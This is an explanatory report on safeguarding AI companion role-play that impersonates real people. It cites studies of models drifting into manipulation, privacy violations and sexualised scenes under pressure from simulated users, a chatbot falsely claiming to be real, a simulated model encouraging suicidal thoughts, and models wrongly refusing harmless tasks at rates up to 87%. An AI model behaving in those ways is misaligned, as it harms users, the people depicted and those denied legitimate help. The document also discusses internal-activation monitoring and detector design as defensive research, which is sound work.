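A check at the start can't catch a scene that changes later. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as AI companions in 1,300 invented situations. Another model played the user and pressed for a particular kind of harmful behavior, such as manipulation or a privacy violation. The harmful behavior appeared in 9.8% of one-exchange conversations and 28.1% of seven-exchange conversations. Of the seven-exchange conversations that contained it, only about one in six had it in the first reply.

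Part of this increase occurs because a longer conversation has more replies that could fail, so it doesn't prove that each reply becomes riskier. But a company still can't judge a companion by its first answer. The rate also differed greatly between models. After seven exchanges, it was 5.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 57.9% for Qwen3-32B, an older model with downloadable weights.

In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven models play fictional characters for more than 100 rounds and inserted test questions at different points. The models gradually lost the character's knowledge and style and went back to their usual behavior. They also became more likely to refuse harmful questions, but in conversations about the character itself they refused more harmless questions too. One model playing a witch, for example, explained how to stage a massacre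 for a television show when the question came first, but refused after 102 rounds.

In Liao's experiment, a simulated user kept pushing the relationship toward harm, while Luz de Araujo's team asked ready-made questions that didn't build toward the test question. A user who slowly turns a friendly scene with the singer into a sexual one is more like Liao's simulated user. Neither team tested personas of real living people, so their percentages don't show how often a model would protect the singer.

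*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) also reports that 35.7% of replies were harmful in 1,586 exchanges with Character.AI, a widely used commercial service. The researchers chose two ordinary companion characters, a boyfriend and a girlfriend, and avoided the many characters that were deliberately made toxic by their creators. Their simulated users went through scenarios designed to expose problems, so the rate in everyday chats is probably lower.

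Restarting from a summary of the conversation may not fix a model that has drifted from its default character. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured this drift in 23 models from ten organizations during long programming sessions and found that it ranged from slight to large. Replacing the earlier conversation with a shorter version, known as compaction, did not reliably restore the original behavior. Programming is very different from romantic role-play, but companion services also have to shorten long histories, and a summary that includes "she agreed to everything" could carry a bad decision into the next chat.

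#### Measuring drift inside the model

A provider can check a model's internal activity, as well as its words, for drift from its usual assistant character. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues recorded this activity while three models played 275 roles. They found a direction in this activity that tracks how close a model is to its assistant character. Coding and how-to questions kept the models close to that character, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature pulled them away.

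The researchers then kept this measure within its normal range. This reduced harmful and bizarre replies without making the models less capable on other tasks. In one simulated conversation, it prevented a model from eventually encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

It is less clear how well this would work for role-play, because a model playing a part is supposed to depart from its usual assistant character. The distance from that character doesn't show whether the model is playing a convincing politician in a satire or a singer who no longer refuses anything, so a strict limit might prevent both. Another part of the system could still use the measurement to decide when to look more closely.

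#### Stepping out of character

A model can also interrupt the scene briefly. *AI YOU Town* (2026) describes a research system for digital twins that gives the model an approved summary of the person instead of unrestricted memories. The system's instructions forbid unsupported claims about real-world identity and require the model to answer truthfully if asked whether it is an AI. A bot with instructions like these could still say "I missed you today", but it should not tell a user that it is real, as a chatbot told Thongbue Wongbandue.

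The main difficulty is telling whether a question is part of the scene. "Are you really here?" may be dialogue if the user has just described the singer climbing through his window, but it is probably sincere if he has asked three times and wants to know which train to take. A model can step out of character whenever it is unsure, because a one-sentence interruption barely bothers a user who is knowingly role-playing.

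*Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, states the underlying principle that a model should never put a coherent persona ahead of the user's safety. The person depicted needs a similar principle to protect them, because a model can keep the user safe and still invent that person's sexual consent.

### How many warnings would be wrong?

Even a good detector makes many mistakes when violations are rare. Suppose a service has one million role-plays and 2% of them break its rules. Its detector catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable ones. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any detector.

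| | Chats | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the rules | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Acceptable | 980,000 | 49,000 | 931,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 67,000 | 933,000 |

Only 27% of the flags would be correct. Automatically ending every flagged chat would cut off almost three acceptable chats for each violation it stopped. Having employees spend two minutes on each flag instead would take more than 2,200 hours, and most of the private chats they read would have broken no rule.

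Checking each reply separately can make this much worse. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of acceptable replies, and its errors were independent, a harmless chat with 20 replies would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Real errors tend to cluster, so the figure would probably be lower, but a detector that looks accurate on single messages can still raise too many false alarms in a long story.

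A second check would help if it made different mistakes. Suppose another detector with the same error rates examined only the 67,000 flagged chats. It would keep 16,200 correct flags and 2,450 wrong ones, so 87% of the remaining flags would be right, but the service would miss 3,800 violations instead of 2,000. The real improvement would be smaller because two similar models are likely to misclassify the same jokes and fictional scenes.

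Published results are weaker than the invented ones. In *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025), a language model supervised 498 short exchanges for problems such as manipulation and boundary violations. It caught 59.4% of the bad exchanges and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the good ones. About 63% of its flags were correct, well above the earlier 27%, but 12.9% of the exchanges in the test were bad. If only 2% had been bad, about 19% of its flags would have been correct.

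Specialized training can improve detection. Liao and colleagues trained a small safety model on failures from their own experiment, which raised the share of test examples it classified correctly from 46.7% to 73.5%. Claude Sonnet 5, a general-purpose model, classified 72.0% correctly without special training. More than 60% of the test examples were unsafe, so these scores are a poor guide to how many false alarms such a system would produce in ordinary traffic.

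Models also refuse harmless requests without any separate detector. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) gave models personas from different social groups and asked them to do routine language tasks. They wrongly refused 1.4% of the time when judging whether one statement followed from another, but 14.7% of the time when judging whether something was offensive. On the offensiveness task, the rate ranged from zero for some models to 87% for one. The experiment didn't involve romance, but it suggests that combining a persona with a sensitive subject can cause many unnecessary refusals.

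The consequences of a flag should therefore depend on how sure the service is. A doubtful flag could make the model reread the whole conversation before replying, which does the user no harm. The service should have much better evidence before it bans an account or shows a chat to an employee. The case is different when a sexual scene may involve a real child, because most people would accept many false alarms to prevent that.

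### Reports, likeness detection and permission registries

Brigham told Indicator that apps seem to rely mainly on reports from affected people, who often don't know that a bot exists. But the service does learn from a report that the person exists and objects, which it can't establish from any chat.

A service could do more with that information than delete one page. It could compare new character definitions with the reported one by meaning, not just exact wording, and send close matches to a moderator. This might catch the singer's bot when it returns as "Lena". It would also produce false matches, since many characters are ambitious brown-haired singers from small towns, so matches should not be removed automatically.

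Likeness detection is meant to find copies of real people before anybody complains. A person gives the service a sample of her face or voice, and its software searches for similar material. This could reveal bots that use a singer's picture under an invented name, but it would miss bots that are only text. A user's ex-girlfriend would have to give her sample to dozens of companies she has never dealt with, in case one of them has a copy of her.

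Companion services also overlap with image generators. IBTimes UK's *Meta's New AI Chatbot Reportedly Sexts While Impersonating Real Women* (2026) mentions criticism of a Meta feature that let users generate images of people with public Instagram accounts. If a user creates the picture with one tool and the conversation with another, a check on either tool alone may miss the combination.

A permission registry would record what people allow. The idea has some support in the entertainment industry. *Dream machine* (2026), a paper on the creative economy, cites a Variety report that the actor Cate Blanchett co-founded RSL Media, a non-profit that works on AI consent for names, images and likenesses. The singer might use a registry to allow parody, forbid romance and name the one company with a license for her voice. A service would look her up when someone created her persona and pass her permissions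 to the model.

The most important design choice is how to treat people who aren't listed in the registry. Assuming that they refuse protects private people, but it could block a satirist whose politician never signed up. If the registry instead assumes consent, it protects only those who have heard of it. One solution is to assume that unlisted people refuse sexual role-play but still allow commentary, satire and ordinary conversation.

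A registry would also have to check identities, or a fan could register as the singer and approve his own bot. Common names would cause problems, because one Anna Schmidt's refusal shouldn't prevent people from writing about every other Anna Schmidt. A registry also helps only if the service checks it. In Vanniall's test, a lookup would have helped at the start, when the chat used her name, but only if the service had kept applying the result to the "fictional" version.

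### What the model can do instead of refusing

When a user asks for a sexual scene with a real person, the model can refuse, keep the scene non-intimate or offer an invented character. Each option has a different drawback for users with legitimate reasons to include a real person.

| Response | Satire | Rehearsing a hard conversation | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the role-play | The user loses the joke | The user may have nobody else to practise with | The user has to write the scene alone |
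| Keep it non-intimate | Little cost unless the joke is sexual | Little cost, since the persona can still be angry or evasive | Romance can continue, but explicit scenes can't |
| Offer an invented character | The joke loses its target | Good enough for general practice, but not for confronting a particular person | Small cost if the user wants a type; large if they want the singer |

Keeping the scene non-intimate usually preserves as much of the role-play as possible. The politician can still boast about his worst decisions, and a woman can still tell her father what he did to her. The model has to limit only what it writes itself, so that users can still mention sexual matters. Someone rehearsing how to report sexual harassment needs to describe it, and she couldn't if the model stopped at the first sexual word.

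Vanniall's supposed fan also said he wanted a rehearsal, and his request to practise meeting her wasn't unreasonable. But a persona that accepts every advance is bad preparation for a real meeting, apart from what it does to the woman it imitates. Muse could have respected her and helped him far more by playing her as friendly and busy, and having her decline an invitation and move on to the next fan.

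Replacing a real person with an invented character works only if the model changes more than the name. If a singer is renamed but keeps her songs, her hometown and her famous divorce, the character is still her. A sensible test is whether people who know her would recognize her. The model can keep the premise, such as a demanding boss or a secret relationship, and replace the biographical details.

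Companies should count these substitutions as refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) told human evaluators to record a reply as a refusal if it seemed helpful but withheld the core of what the user had asked for. By that standard, a model refuses a satirist when it offers an invented politician instead of the real one, however friendly the reply. A company that counted only flat refusals could report an improvement while its users got no more of what they wanted.

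The tone of a refusal matters as well. *SpecEval* (2025) compared how three models answered a request for a deceptive message from someone posing as a recruiter. All three declined, but the evaluation marked two of them down for sounding judgmental and accepted GPT-4.1's one-sentence refusal. A lecture would be even less appropriate for a lonely user who wants to talk to a singer, because that user usually isn't trying to deceive anyone.

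Older models often gave the same short refusal whatever the request. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72% of 144 bare refusals by GPT-4o were identical. Newer models vary their wording more and give reasons. One older pattern is still useful, though. A Llama model sometimes declined to write explicit content and, in the same sentence, offered to help with other story ideas. This tells the user where the limit is and lets them continue.

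A model can sometimes refuse without leaving the role. In the experiment by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, Gemini was playing the teenager Juno MacGuff when it was asked, as a test, for Minnie Mouse's home address. It answered, "I'm Juno MacGuff, not some Disney character's personal assistant." The refusal was unnecessary because Minnie Mouse is a cartoon character, but a model playing a real singer could use the same technique to change the subject when a scene becomes too intimate. If the user keeps pushing, or seems to believe that the singer herself is rejecting him, the model should say plainly that it is software and that she isn't involved.

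### Models that run at home

Most of these measures stop applying when someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer. Free software such as SillyTavern lets users combine the model with saved character definitions. No company receives the prompt, so none can screen it, look up the singer in a registry or act on a report. The user can also remove any on-screen warning.

The model still has whatever safeguards its maker trained into it, and these vary widely. In tests by Liao and colleagues, the downloadable models' average rates of unsafe conversations ranged from 7% to 43%, a similar spread to that of closed models. But users can train a downloaded model further, and may unintentionally weaken its safeguards. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) trained a small Llama model to play characters better. The model's role-play score rose from 21.5 to 27.6, while its average score for safely handling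 harmful requests fell from 95.1 to 83.3.

Providers can make that damage less likely before they release a model, but they can't take back a copy someone has already downloaded. Other companies can act only when something leaves the user's computer. A hosting site can reject the character definition if he uploads it, and a social platform can remove a screenshot or a cloned voice. If he shares nothing, no one else is likely to learn the persona exists.

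This has some benefit for the person depicted, because the ex-girlfriend's messages stay on a machine that already held them instead of going to a company. But if she finds out about the bot, the only person she can ask to delete it is the man who made it.
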